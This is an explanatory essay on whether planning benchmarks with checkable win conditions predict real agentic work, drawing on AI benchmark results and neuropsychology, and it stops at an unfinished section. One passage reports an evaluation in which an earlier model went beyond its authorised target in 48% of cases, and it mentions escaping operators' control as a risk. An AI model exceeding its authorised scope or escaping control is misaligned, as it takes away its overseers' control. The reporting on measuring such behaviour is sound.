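# Do planning benchmarks with crisp win conditions predict real-world agentic capability?

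## The question and the terms it uses

A planning benchmark is a standard set of problems used to measure how well a system finds a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Many planning benchmarks for AI are games or puzzles, because a program can check whether the player has won. People who follow AI often treat the scores as evidence of how well AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) would handle long tasks that no program can grade. How far that inference holds is an empirical question, and two results for a single model give reason to doubt it.

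ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Human evaluators judged about 21% of the model's work on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, to be at least as good as a professional's, according to the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

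Even given these two numbers, games could still be an excellent guide to which model will do best on freelance projects, or to how fast the 21% will rise. Whether they are depends on what "predict" means and on exactly how games differ from jobs.

### Games, jobs and the software around a model

In *Evaluating Planning Through Play*, Cunningham, Bavelier and Green describe planning as simulating a sequence of steps toward a goal and then executing it. They also note that the tasks psychologists commonly use to measure planning in people often don't correlate with one another, so the word may cover several skills. AI tests that are said to measure planning may also measure different skills.

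PlanBench is a clear example of a planning benchmark. A model reads a problem as text and writes a plan, which counts as valid or invalid. The results in Stanford AIMS Lab's *PlanBench* cover 11,076 items and 42 test-takers, with correct answers scored 1 and wrong answers 0. *HeroBench* (2025) sets longer problems inside a virtual world built on an online game.

A benchmark has a crisp win condition if its goal is fixed in advance and a program can check whether the goal has been achieved, without human judgement. The player may or may not know the goal. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to work out what counts as winning by trying things, but the game's rules always determine whether the level is complete. The program's check can also be wrong. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) cites an audit of ten widely used agent benchmarks, seven of which either let a trivial agent pass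 or gave credit for incorrect work.

In an open-ended task, the goal, the permitted steps and the standard of success are only partly given, so people must work out or judge the rest. Commissioned design work is an example. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried marking freelance projects against itemised checklists, but found that work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards. They instead had human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

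Many tests fall between a puzzle and a real job. Terminal-Bench gives agents 89 realistic tasks with crisp win conditions in a command-line environment, the kind of text interface programmers use every day, and records success or failure on each. This combination matters because a game differs from a job in at least two ways. It is artificial and it is easy to mark, and either difference could cause a gap between game scores and job scores.

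Agentic capability is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps by acting, observing results and adjusting. For example, an agent that repairs a faulty program runs it, reads the error message, changes a line and runs it again. A planning benchmark may not test this ability, since an agent can write out a complete plan for a text puzzle in one go, without observing any results or adjusting. ARC-AGI-3 does test it, because an agent can learn the rules of its games only by making moves.

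A harness, which some authors call a scaffold, is the software around an AI model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. The harness can have a very large effect on scores. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, but its best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, under which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. Mazeika and colleagues prescribe no particular agent design for the freelance projects, so comparing a game score with a project score probably means comparing two harnesses as well as two kinds of task.

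### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that game scores predict real-world capability may be about level, meaning that a high score implies a high rate of success at real work. An agent that wins nearly every game should then complete nearly every project. Astra's two results are strong evidence against this version of the claim, at least for these games and these projects.

The claim may instead be about ranking, meaning that agents that win more games also complete more projects. Suppose three agents win 99%, 90% and 70% of their games and complete 21%, 12% and 4% of their projects (these numbers are invented). The win rates rank the agents correctly, but they are a very poor guide to how much work each agent can do.

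Or the claim may be that scores on games and on real work rise together over time. This has some superficial support. Every leading system scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*), and the best agent in the original Remote Labor Index study completed 2.5% of the projects. Both numbers have since gone up a great deal. But so has nearly everything else about AI, so the shared rise doesn't show whether the better player among current models is also the better worker. The trend can also break simply because a score of 99.9% has almost no room left to rise.

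Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others, and which claim matters depends on the decision. A company choosing between two models needs only the ranking. A forecaster estimating when agents will be able to do a certain job needs the trend. Someone assessing whether a particular model could carry out a dangerous project without help today needs to know its level of capability, and an accurate ranking is little help with that.

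### Correlation and its square

Most of the evidence on this question consists of correlations. A correlation coefficient, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relation. For game scores and work scores, each agent has two differences from the average, one on each measure. The coefficient is the average product of these differences over all agents, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of each measure. It ranges from −1 to 1. If the two scores are plotted against each other, the points fall exactly on a rising line when r is 1 and exactly on a falling line when r is −1. When r is 0, the scores have no straight-line relation. A rank correlation applies the same calculation to the agents' ranks on the two measures, ignoring the size of the gaps between their scores.

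The square of the correlation r is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight line based on the other accounts for. At a correlation of 0.5, that share is 25%, and predicting agents' work scores from their game scores gives a typical error only about 13% smaller than guessing the average for every agent. At a correlation of 0.9, the share is 81% and the typical error shrinks by more than half.

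Because r compares each agent with the average, it doesn't measure the level of the scores. Dividing every work score by ten would not change the correlation with the game scores. A related statistic, R², can test the level by comparing predicted scores with actual ones. It equals 1 when the predictions are perfect and falls below zero when they are worse than guessing the average each time.

Ndzomga shows that predictions can rank agents accurately while getting their scores wrong. The study took eight agent benchmarks and tried to predict agents' results on all of a benchmark's tasks from their results on some of them. With the best choice of tasks for each benchmark, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 whichever agents Ndzomga held out for the test. R² was 0.90 when the test held out one agent at a time, 0.65 when it held out all the agents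 that shared a harness, and 0.54 when it held out a random fifth. On one web-browsing benchmark, R² was negative while the rank correlation remained above 0.90. This happens because a change that stretches or shifts every agent's score makes the predicted scores inaccurate but leaves the order intact. These predictions are all from part of a benchmark to the whole of the same benchmark. A game differs from a job much more than that, so the high rank correlations in this study don't guarantee that agents' ranking on a game will predict their ranking on a job.

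Release dates make correlations between AI benchmarks harder to interpret. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, using the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve of its benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. In a factor analysis, which summarises many scores with a few underlying quantities, the leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor, so a ranking of models released months apart reflects their age to a large extent.

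It is less certain how much of the agreement between benchmarks would remain after adjusting for release date. When Zhu adjusted every score this way, the leading factor's share fell to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so there may have been no real drop. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better. A fairer test of the ranking claim compares models released at about the same time.

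Finally, a correlation can only be measured if scores vary, so a game that every new model wins can't be used to predict which of them is better at real work. In the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting of reasoning effort, including none. Ndzomga borrows a formula from the theory of school testing, in which the information a task gives about an agent's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of solving the task. That comes to 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 99% of the time.

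### What the test should predict, and what it looks like

Psychologists call the real-world outcome that a test is supposed to predict the criterion. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, saying that an evaluation has predictive validity if its scores predict performance in deployment. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) adds a harder requirement, incremental validity, which a benchmark meets only if it tells us something that general measures of capability don't. A planning game could correlate well with professional work merely because newer and more capable models do better at both. In that case, a forecaster who already had a general capability score would gain nothing from running the game. Zhu's leaderboard can't establish either kind of validity, since it compares its benchmarks only with one another, not with an outside criterion.

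Neuropsychologists, who test people with brain injuries or dementia, faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Doctors and courts ask them whether a patient can hold a job, manage money or live alone, but many of their tests were designed to locate brain damage. In 1996, Franzen and Wilhelm distinguished two properties of such tests (recounted in Marcotte, Schmitter-Edgecombe and colleagues, 2022, *Neuropsychology and the Prediction of Everyday Functioning*). Veridicality is how well a test score predicts performance in everyday life, and verisimilitude is how closely the test resembles everyday tasks. The older term "ecological validity" can mean either or both, which has caused much confusion.

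Driving tests illustrate both terms. The theory test, with its questions about signs and stopping distances, looks nothing like driving, so it has much less verisimilitude than the road test. But a test's resemblance to driving doesn't establish its veridicality. To establish that, someone would have to follow the candidates for some years and compare their test results with how they drove. The theory test may well predict this better, since a road test samples a short stretch of a candidate's most careful behaviour.

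Even then, the criterion would have to be chosen carefully. Crash records are an obvious choice but a flawed measure of driving ability. Marcotte and colleagues point out that crashes are rare, that often only the severe ones reach the authorities, and that crashes depend on mileage, road conditions and other drivers. A good driving test could therefore correlate poorly with crash records. The same concern applies to the Remote Labor Index, which closely resembles paid work but is still a sample that stands in for it.

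ARC Prize describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and says that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. It thus concedes that the games have limited verisimilitude, but this does not settle the veridicality of the scores, meaning whether they predict real-world capability.

### Why forecasters want games to work

If games predicted real-world capability, forecasting would be much easier. Games have clear outcomes, and the same game can be rerun on a new model or on the same model with one setting changed. For example, ARC Prize published twelve scores for Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two harnesses.

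Games also take less human labour than benchmarks built from real work, though they aren't always cheaper to run. Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, whereas Ndzomga puts the median cost of running one agent on a well-known set of 50 software repairs at $163. To assemble the 240 projects of the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers, and the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. People then have to inspect every deliverable by hand. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own research group's everyday tasks. They also found this more laborious than running a standard benchmark, though they think it represents real work better.

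Realistic tests of the tasks that matter most to risk would be dangerous as well as laborious. If an agent carried out a long cyberattack or escaped its operators' control under fully realistic conditions, the test itself would cause the harm, so developers build substitutes. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI wrote an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its intended scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none.

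*Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 public benchmark questions onto the capabilities named in the European Union's AI Act. The analysis found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Forecasters therefore have to infer those abilities from tests of something else, such as planning games.

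## What a checkable goal does for the planner

A crisp win condition makes a game easier to play as well as easy to score. The player can compare any position with the goal, try out moves mentally and know when to stop. Someone doing a job usually lacks at least some of this help, so a game score may not measure part of what the job requires.

### The formal planning problem

AI researchers usually describe a planning problem with five parts: a set of possible states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule f, a start state s₀ and a set of goal states S_G. A state describes everything about the situation at one moment that matters to the problem. Each state allows only some actions. If the planner takes an allowed action a in state s, the transition rule gives the resulting state, f(s, a).

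A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Action a₁ turns s₀ into s₁ = f(s₀, a₁), then a₂ turns s₁ into s₂ = f(s₁, a₂), and so on. The plan solves the problem if each action is allowed in the state where it is applied and the final state, sₙ, is in S_G. This approach goes back to STRIPS, a planning program that Fikes and Nilsson introduced in 1971. Research on planning with language models still uses it, for example in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) and the survey *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025).

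The goal is a set of states because many states may satisfy it. In Blocksworld, a standard test problem in which the planner stacks blocks on a table, the goal might be to have block A on block B. Every arrangement with A on B is then a goal state, wherever block C is. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) writes each state as a list of facts, such as "A is on the table" and "nothing is on top of A". Each action is defined by the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes.

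Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, lists the assumptions usually made in the formal problem. These include that the world changes only when the planner acts, that actions have predictable outcomes, and that the planner can observe the whole state. Nau adds that most real environments violate these assumptions, which is acceptable if the resulting errors are rare and don't have severe consequences.

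### A three-move Tower of London problem

The Tower of London is a puzzle that the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice designed to detect planning problems in patients with damage to the frontal lobes. It has three beads of different colours and three pegs, which hold at most three, two and one beads. The player moves one bead at a time, always from the top of a peg, and has to turn a start arrangement into a goal arrangement in the fewest moves. The beads can be arranged in 36 ways, which gives 1,260 problems. *Algorithms for the adaptive assessment of procedural knowledge and skills* (Brancaccio, de Chiusole and Stefanutti, 2022) points out that Shallice's test uses only 12 of them.

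Here is a problem that takes three moves, with the beads on each peg listed from the bottom up. The player sees only the start and the goal (the last row) and has to find the steps between them.

| | Left peg (holds 3) | Middle peg (holds 2) | Right peg (holds 1) | Goal reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | green, red | blue | empty | No |
| Red moves to the right peg | green | blue | red | No |
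| Green moves to the middle peg | empty | blue, green | red | No |
| Red moves to the left peg | red | blue, green | empty | Yes |

The player can begin by comparing the start with the goal. Blue is already in place. Green has to go from the left peg to the middle one. Red is on the correct peg but is on top of green, so it has to move to another peg and return after green has moved. Red needs two moves and green needs one, so no plan can be shorter than three moves.

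Red has to wait on the right peg, because on the middle one it would take the last space and green couldn't follow. A computer program can find the same plan without this reasoning by trying every legal move. It can reach four arrangements in one move, four new ones in two, and six new ones in three, one of which is the goal.

The program can then stop. It has already tested the start and all eight arrangements within two moves of it, and none was the goal. Its plan is therefore as short as possible as well as correct, and the program can check both without anyone's judgment.

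Because every outcome is certain, a player can work out all three moves before touching a bead, though not everyone does. *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning* (Brancaccio, de Chiusole and colleagues, 2025) compared a model of players who plan everything in advance with a model of players who plan as they go. The first was the better fit for people aged 14 and over, and the second for children aged 4 to 8. Researchers still disagree about whether the test mainly measures high-level control of thinking, lower-level procedural planning or working memory.

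### An errand with parts missing

Suppose an office worker has to buy a leaving present for a colleague. Her team has collected £60, and the party is at four o'clock.

She knows part of the start state, such as the time and the money, but not what the shops have in stock or what her colleague already owns. She has no list of actions. She could visit any of dozens of shops, ask the colleague's best friend for ideas, or buy a voucher instead of an object. She mostly has to guess the transition rule, since she can't be sure how long a queue will take.

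The goal is the hardest part to write down. A program could check that the present arrives by four and costs no more than £60. But the main aim is for the colleague to like it, and nobody can specify the set of states in which that is true.

She could still turn the errand into something close to a formal problem by deciding to buy a particular book from a particular shop. The rest would then be nearly as easy as moving beads, but most of the difficulty was in choosing the book. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) surveys research that uses language models for this preparatory work of constructing the formal problem.

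### Six things that games supply

Most games supply six things that the errand wholly or partly lacks. The most important is probably a stated goal. Without one, the planner has to work out what would count as success, and often keep revising the answer. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) describes an architect whose client has given only a rough idea of the family's needs and a budget that the architect "will multiply by 1.5 or 2" before accepting. The architect thinks of other requirements only when working on the relevant part of the house. For example, the architect asks how cold the winters get when thinking about the heating.

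A game also gives the planner a fixed list of legal moves. Without such a list, a planner must think of options, decide when to stop looking for more, and work out which are permitted. Simon's examples of building materials an architect could consider include ice and camel's hides. A chess program rejects an illegal move, but nothing physically prevents the office worker from taking money from the coffee fund. An AI agent with access to a computer can often take unauthorised actions too, which is why OpenAI tests whether its models stay within their authorised scope.

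In the Tower of London puzzle, the player can see everything that matters. When the state isn't visible, the planner has to decide what it needs to know, find it out and keep checking that it is still true. Nau gives the example of a robot fetching an object. The robot may not know where the object is, a navigation error may take it to the wrong room, or someone may load a different object onto it. Simon contrasts real robots with a program by Terry Winograd that moved simulated blocks. The program had a complete and accurate description of its world, so anything it proved from that description was true there.

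Games also show the player when the task is over. In the computerised Tower of London used in *Developmental trajectories of metacognitive processing and executive function*, a counter showed how many moves were left, and at the end of each problem the screen showed whether the player had solved it. A freelancer has to inspect the work and decide when it is good enough to stop. This is hard because, as Simon notes, a finished design can meet every requirement the designer remembers to check and still violate one from an earlier stage.

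Being able to retry also helps the planner. If a player can restart a level, a bad guess takes a few minutes and yields some information. Outside games, the effects of a bad guess may be permanent, so the planner has to judge which steps it can undo and learn as much as possible before taking the others. Architects make models partly for this reason, but models don't reveal every problem. Simon mentions Frank Lloyd Wright's leaking roofs and the Seagram Building, whose surface changed colour in New York's air.

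Finally, a game player usually has no competing duties. The office worker may have to take calls, get back for a meeting at two and make sure that everyone signs the card. She needs to remember these things while doing something else, notice when each is due and decide which can be put off. Puzzles rarely require this, which is one reason neuropsychologists developed the Multiple Errands Test, in which patients carry out several real errands.

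### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, called a problem well structured to the extent that a mechanical test can check any proposed solution and the solver can represent all the states, moves and relevant knowledge. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the solver's model must also predict the effects of its actions with complete accuracy. All of this must take a practical amount of computation. A problem that falls short of these conditions is ill structured, and designing a house meets almost none of them.

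Simon thought there was no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, mainly because of the condition about computation. Every chess position has a best move in principle, but no player can search far enough to be sure of finding it. A chess program therefore makes a rough estimate of how good each position is and chooses the move that scores best. The crisp win condition applies only at the end of the game, so it is little direct help in choosing the twelfth move. The opponent may also reply unexpectedly, and the program then has to search again. Simon concluded that chess is well structured while the player considers a single move, but ill structured over the whole game.

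Simon saw the same pattern in design. At any moment, an architect is working on a fairly clear subproblem, such as the heating. He also quotes an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. About fourteen departments each had a reasonably well-defined job, such as placing the guns or arranging the engines. The hardest stage came when their requirements overlapped and they had to meet and agree on compromises.

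Simon concluded, optimistically for AI, that if ill-structured problems break down into well-structured pieces, a program that can solve the pieces needs no fundamentally new mechanism to solve the whole problem. It needs only a large memory and a way to retrieve the right considerations at the right time. This is a good theoretical reason to expect game scores to predict real work. But the prediction could fail when the pieces interact, because, as Simon warned, a designer who works piece by piece may neglect those interactions.

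Today's language models arguably have the large memory that Simon had in mind. GPT-6 Astra can win games, but it did far worse on freelance projects. Retrieving and coordinating the right considerations may be harder than Simon expected, or something else may be missing.

Rittel and Webber were much more pessimistic in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called social policy problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of science. They argued that nobody can definitively describe a policy problem, and that a diverse society has no undisputed public good against which to judge a solution. A bigger memory wouldn't help with either difficulty. An architect can ask the client what they want, but a city planner who asks the public will get conflicting answers. Most freelance projects are probably closer to the architect's case, because a single client decides whether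 to accept the work.

### Decisions without a right answer

The neuropsychologist Elkhonon Goldberg drew a related distinction between "veridical" decisions, which have a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is deciding, and agent-centred decisions, which depend on the decider's own preferences and priorities. Podell, Funk and Goldberg (2012), in *Agent-Centered Decision Making in Normal and Abnormal Cognition*, give working out which day of the week 15 September 4937 will be as an example of a veridical decision. Choosing between medical school and engineering school is agent-centred. Goldberg and Podell, in *Adaptive versus Veridical Decision Making and the Frontal Lobes*, call agent-centred decisions "adaptive" and argue that the prefrontal cortex is especially important for them.

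Podell and colleagues argue that the most important decisions in life are agent-centred, meaning they depend on the person's own preferences, but that nearly all standard tests of frontal-lobe function are veridical, meaning they have right answers. Goldberg and Podell therefore developed the Cognitive Bias Task. In each of its 60 trials, people see a simple shape, then two more, and choose whichever of those two they prefer. The score depends on how closely their choices resemble the original shapes. Two comparison versions use the same shapes but ask people to choose the more similar or the more different one, so there is a right answer.

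Podell and colleagues describe a study that gave these tasks to people addicted to heroin and to a matched control group. The groups differed strikingly when they chose by preference, but not in the versions with a right answer. This is some evidence that tests with right answers can miss real differences between people. Podell and colleagues also infer that addiction impairs agent-centred decisions, but impairment is hard to infer from a test with no wrong answers. The addicted group also did worse on the Iowa Gambling Task, which Podell and colleagues class as essentially veridical because some of its choices are better than others, so veridical tests can detect some differences between the groups.

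Goldberg's term "veridical" is easy to confuse with "veridicality", and Parsons (2016) discusses both in one chapter on ecological validity. The Tower of London is veridical in Goldberg's sense because the beads either match the goal or they don't. We can't infer its veridicality from this, because that depends on how well scores predict the way test-takers function in daily life.

Freelance work falls somewhere between Goldberg's two kinds of decision. A client might be happy with any of a hundred logos, so there is no single right answer. But many other logos would be wrong, so the choice isn't just a matter of the freelancer's taste.

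### What hard games still demand

Games with all six supplies can still be extremely hard. A computer can check a plan by running it, but finding one can be much harder. Even deciding whether a formal planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete in general, so no known method can handle every large case in a reasonable time.

Hard games therefore require efficient search. They also require foresight. Even the three-move bead problem takes a little, since red has to leave its own peg before it can return to the right place. In a long game, a player who makes a serious mistake has to notice it and make a new plan. Real work requires all of these abilities. An agent that can't recover from errors when retrying is easy probably won't do so when retrying is hard.

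If this is right, a low score may be more informative than a high one. A low score could show that the agent lacks an ability the job also needs, while a high score shows only that it has the abilities the game needs. However, a low score can have other causes, such as a harness that discards what the model has learned. Some jobs also need less search than a hard game, because the worker can ask a colleague or reuse an old solution. Simon's architect, for example, doesn't face an ill-structured problem if he uses a standard house design.

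The table below gives rough judgements of how far seven tasks supply each kind of help.

| Task | Stated goal | List of legal moves | Visible or well-defined state | Feedback that ends the task | Cheap retries | No competing duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of London | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in computerised versions | Partly: beads can go back, but extra moves count against the player | Yes |
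| Blocksworld | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once a program checks the plan | Depends on the test | Yes |
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by starting a new game | Yes |
| Long video game | Usually, but the player sets many subgoals | Yes, as a set of controls | Partly: one screen at a time | Yes, but often after many hours | Yes, from a saved position | Mostly |
| Goal-hidden game | No | Controls yes, their effects no | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Yes |
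| Shopping errand | Partly | No | Partly | Rarely | Few | No |
| Freelance project | Partly: a written brief | No | Partly: the client's files | No, only the client's later verdict | Few | Rarely |

Chess and the Tower of London have almost identical rows in the table, although chess is vastly harder, so the number of aids a task provides is a poor guide to its difficulty. A freelance project lacks most of the aids that chess provides, so if a model wins at chess but fails at freelance work, we can't tell from the comparison which missing aid caused the failure. Games that hide their goal, like those in ARC-AGI-3, are a better test of how much a stated goal helps because they leave most of the other aids in place.

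## Patients who pass planning tests and fail at errands

Some people with brain injuries do well on puzzles and intelligence tests but can't keep a job or get through a shopping list. Most of them could do these things before the injury, so it presumably took away an ability that daily life requires and the tests don't measure. Their cases are probably the best-known evidence that a person can be good at well-defined problems and bad at loosely defined ones.

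The injuries are in the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead, and neuropsychologists call the pattern the frontal lobe paradox. It can harm patients, because an assessor who trusts the scores may decide that a patient needs no care or is pretending.

### Three people with head injuries

*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three patients whose head injuries involved the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. Two of them also did well on various standard tests of frontal lobe function, which makes them the clearest examples of patients who pass such tests but fail at errands.

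These standard tests are meant to measure executive function, the mental processes that organise goal-directed behaviour. They included card sorting, verbal fluency and trail making (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022, *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*). In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the patient must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards. In a verbal fluency test, the patient lists as many words of a given kind as possible, such as words beginning with F. In the harder part of the Trail Making Test, the patient joins scattered numbers and letters in alternating order.

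None of these is strictly a planning test, so the three patients alone don't show that someone can plan well in a puzzle and badly in a shop. Some later patients come closer to showing this.

According to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, Shallice and Burgess suspected that the standard tests were missing something because they rarely require people to organise their behaviour for more than a few minutes or to manage tasks that compete for their time. Shallice and Burgess therefore devised two tests that require both, and all three patients had severe difficulties with each test.

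### The Six Elements Test and the Multiple Errands Test

In the Six Elements Test, a person has 15 minutes to work on six simple tasks and tries to score as highly as possible. The tasks come in two sets of three. The version used in *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* has two tasks each of picture naming, arithmetic and dictation. People can switch between tasks whenever they like, subject to a few rules. The best-known rule is that they mustn't do two tasks of the same kind in a row. In the stroke version, the score depends on how many tasks a person attempts while keeping to the rules.

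A child could do most of the individual items. The hard part is leaving a task unfinished and moving on without a signal to switch. An even split would give each task two and a half minutes. Someone who spends six minutes on the first task has less than two minutes for each of the other five, and someone absorbed in the arithmetic may never reach the pictures. Shallice and Burgess's patients typically made this mistake of spending too long on individual tasks.

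The Multiple Errands Test takes place among real shops. Shallice and Burgess used a street near a London hospital. Patients had to buy things such as a brown loaf and a packet of pastilles, and gather the information they needed to send a postcard, while following rules such as spending as little money as possible.

Tranel, in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, moved the test to a shopping mall in Iowa. It had eleven tasks: six purchases, four pieces of information to collect and one check-in. Observers used Shallice and Burgess's scheme, which has four types of error. An inefficiency is a failure to use a better strategy, such as making two trips to a shop when one would do. A rule break is any violation of the listed rules. An interpretation failure is a misunderstanding of what a task requires, and a task failure is a task omitted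 or not completed satisfactorily. The main score is the total number of errors, and even the 20 people without brain damage averaged 3.4.

Both tests have fairly clear goals, although researchers usually call them open-ended. An observer can easily check whether someone has bought a brown loaf. The Six Elements Test also has a short list of permitted activities, and everything the person needs is on the table. It mainly lacks two of the six aids that most games supply: feedback that ends a task and freedom from competing duties. A vague goal therefore can't easily explain the patients' failures on it. Their failures suggest that a person can fail simply because nobody says when to switch tasks.

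### EVR, who couldn't choose a restaurant

In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio reported the case of a man they called EVR. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe him as prudent and responsible in his personal and professional life until he had surgery for a brain tumour at 35. The surgery damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

EVR's measured intelligence remained superior, and other neurological and neuropsychological examinations found nothing wrong. But he could no longer meet his responsibilities at work or at home, and the change persisted eight years later. Because he tested so well, people thought he was malingering. Eslinger and Damasio did not find the same change in patients with damage higher up or further to the side in the frontal lobes.

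EVR could spend hours deciding where to eat. He discussed each restaurant's menu, seating and atmosphere, and drove round to see how busy they were, but still couldn't choose. Goldberg would call this an agent-centred decision, since the best restaurant depends on what the diner wants. EVR could think of relevant considerations, so he probably had trouble weighing them or deciding that he had weighed them enough.

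Tranel writes that patients with this kind of damage often perform normally on the Tower of London, card sorting and trail making, and cites EVR as an example of excellent laboratory performance alongside terrible real-world behaviour. But some laboratory tasks do detect these patients' impairment, including the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people repeatedly choose between decks of cards and have to learn from their winnings and losses which decks are better. Tranel judged that researchers had still largely not explored whether scores on the gambling task predict everyday behaviour.

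### The architect who thought the problem was simple

In 2000, Goel and Grafman reported on how an architect with damage to the right prefrontal cortex handled an ill-structured problem. They asked him to redesign their laboratory space and gave the same job to a healthy architect of similar age and education.

The patient understood the assignment and remarked that it was a very simple problem. He still had his professional knowledge, and he used it skilfully while working out what the design would need. But he couldn't move from structuring the problem to solving it. Two thirds of the session had passed before he began a preliminary design. He then produced three separate fragments, developed none of them, and never got to working out the details.

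Simon thought ill-structured problems required a large memory. Goel and Grafman's patient had one, and he retrieved at least some of the right considerations, but he couldn't turn them into a design. This is some evidence that a designer needs more than memory, though it is limited because the study compared him with only one healthy architect, and healthy architects differ from one another.

York University's *The Differential Roles of the Prefrontal Cortex in Real-World Problem Solving* attributes the contrast to how well structured the problems are. Frontal patients often perform well on well-structured laboratory tasks, such as the Tower of Hanoi (a relative of the Tower of London that uses disks instead of beads), but struggle with real-world problems, which are partly ill structured.

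A larger, later study, *Right BA 10 lesions impair performance on real-world planning* (Goel, Gossai and colleagues, 2023), tested patients with prefrontal damage on both tower tasks and real-world planning tasks. Patients with damage to the right side of area 10, at the very front of the brain, did badly on the real-world tasks but not on the tower tasks. They approached the real-world problems much more concretely than other participants did and found it hard to stay abstract enough. This result is more relevant to planning benchmarks than the 1991 cases are, because the tests these patients passed were tests of planning.

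### An intention that nothing brings back

Shallice and Burgess argued that their patients struggled because they couldn't reactivate an intention after a delay unless something in front of them signalled it. They ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations.

Someone starting the Six Elements Test might intend to leave the arithmetic after two or three minutes. But nothing on the arithmetic page refers to the pictures, so the person has to remember to switch without a prompt. The same person might repeat the instructions perfectly if asked, because the question would be a prompt. In the Tower of London, by contrast, the goal arrangement is usually in view, and looking at it reminds the player what remains to be done.

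If this explanation is right, a reminder should help even when it contains no advice. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier study in which patients performed better on a similar test when they heard an occasional sound meant to break their concentration and turn their attention back to the overall goal.

Smith and colleagues also tested whether patients become more stuck in a task the longer they spend on it. People judged either pictures or words on a screen, and a small change in a shape signalled when to switch from one to the other. Healthy people responded as fast after twelve trials of one task as after four, while patients took about two thirds of a second longer after twelve. This fits the idea of immersion, but a faint visual cue marked every switch, so the experiment didn't test whether people could remember to switch without help.

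Other patients seem to know what to do but don't do it. In an abstract from the *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration*, patients with left frontal damage failed a version of the Six Elements Test mainly because they broke its rules, not because their strategies were bad. *Cognitive structure of executive deficits in patients with frontal lesions* (2005) asked ten people whose frontal tumours had been removed to plan and prepare a meal. Their cooking went markedly wrong, although they were unimpaired at script generation, which only requires listing the steps of an activity.

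The delayed-intention account works well for patients who spend too long on one task, but it fits EVR and the architect less well. EVR hadn't forgotten that he was choosing a restaurant, and a reminder to get on with the design probably wouldn't have helped the architect produce the missing drawings.

### A weakened supervisory system

A model that Shallice had developed with the psychologist Donald Norman offers a more general explanation. In this model, familiar situations trigger familiar actions without much thought, as when a driver sees a red light and brakes. When habit would produce the wrong action or none, a supervisory system has to intervene by strengthening one possible action and holding back the others.

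If an injury weakened this supervisory system, the patient's surroundings would determine what they did next. In the Six Elements Test, a half-finished page of sums strongly prompts the patient to do another sum. In a shopping street, a window display might distract them from item seven on the list. But when an examiner sits across the table and presents one problem at a time, there are few other prompts to follow, so a patient with a weak supervisory system could still do well.

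But card sorting seems to require supervision too. When the rule changes, the patient has to suppress a habit, such as sorting by colour, that has been right ten times in a row. If the supervisory system were a single thing, damage to it should impair card sorting as well as errands. In *Strategy application disorder*, Burgess (2000) points to striking dissociations between tests of multitasking and tests of card sorting and verbal fluency, and concludes that executive function must have at least some separable parts. The supervisory account can accommodate this by dividing the system into parts, but it then explains less, because each new dissociation may require another part.

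In the 2023 study, damage to the right side of area 10 impaired real-world planning but did not make patients' performance depend on whether a problem was novel. Goel and colleagues see this as a further problem for the idea that the supervisory system handles situations without a routine solution, because patients should then struggle with every sort of unfamiliar problem.

### The examiner as part of the patient's planning

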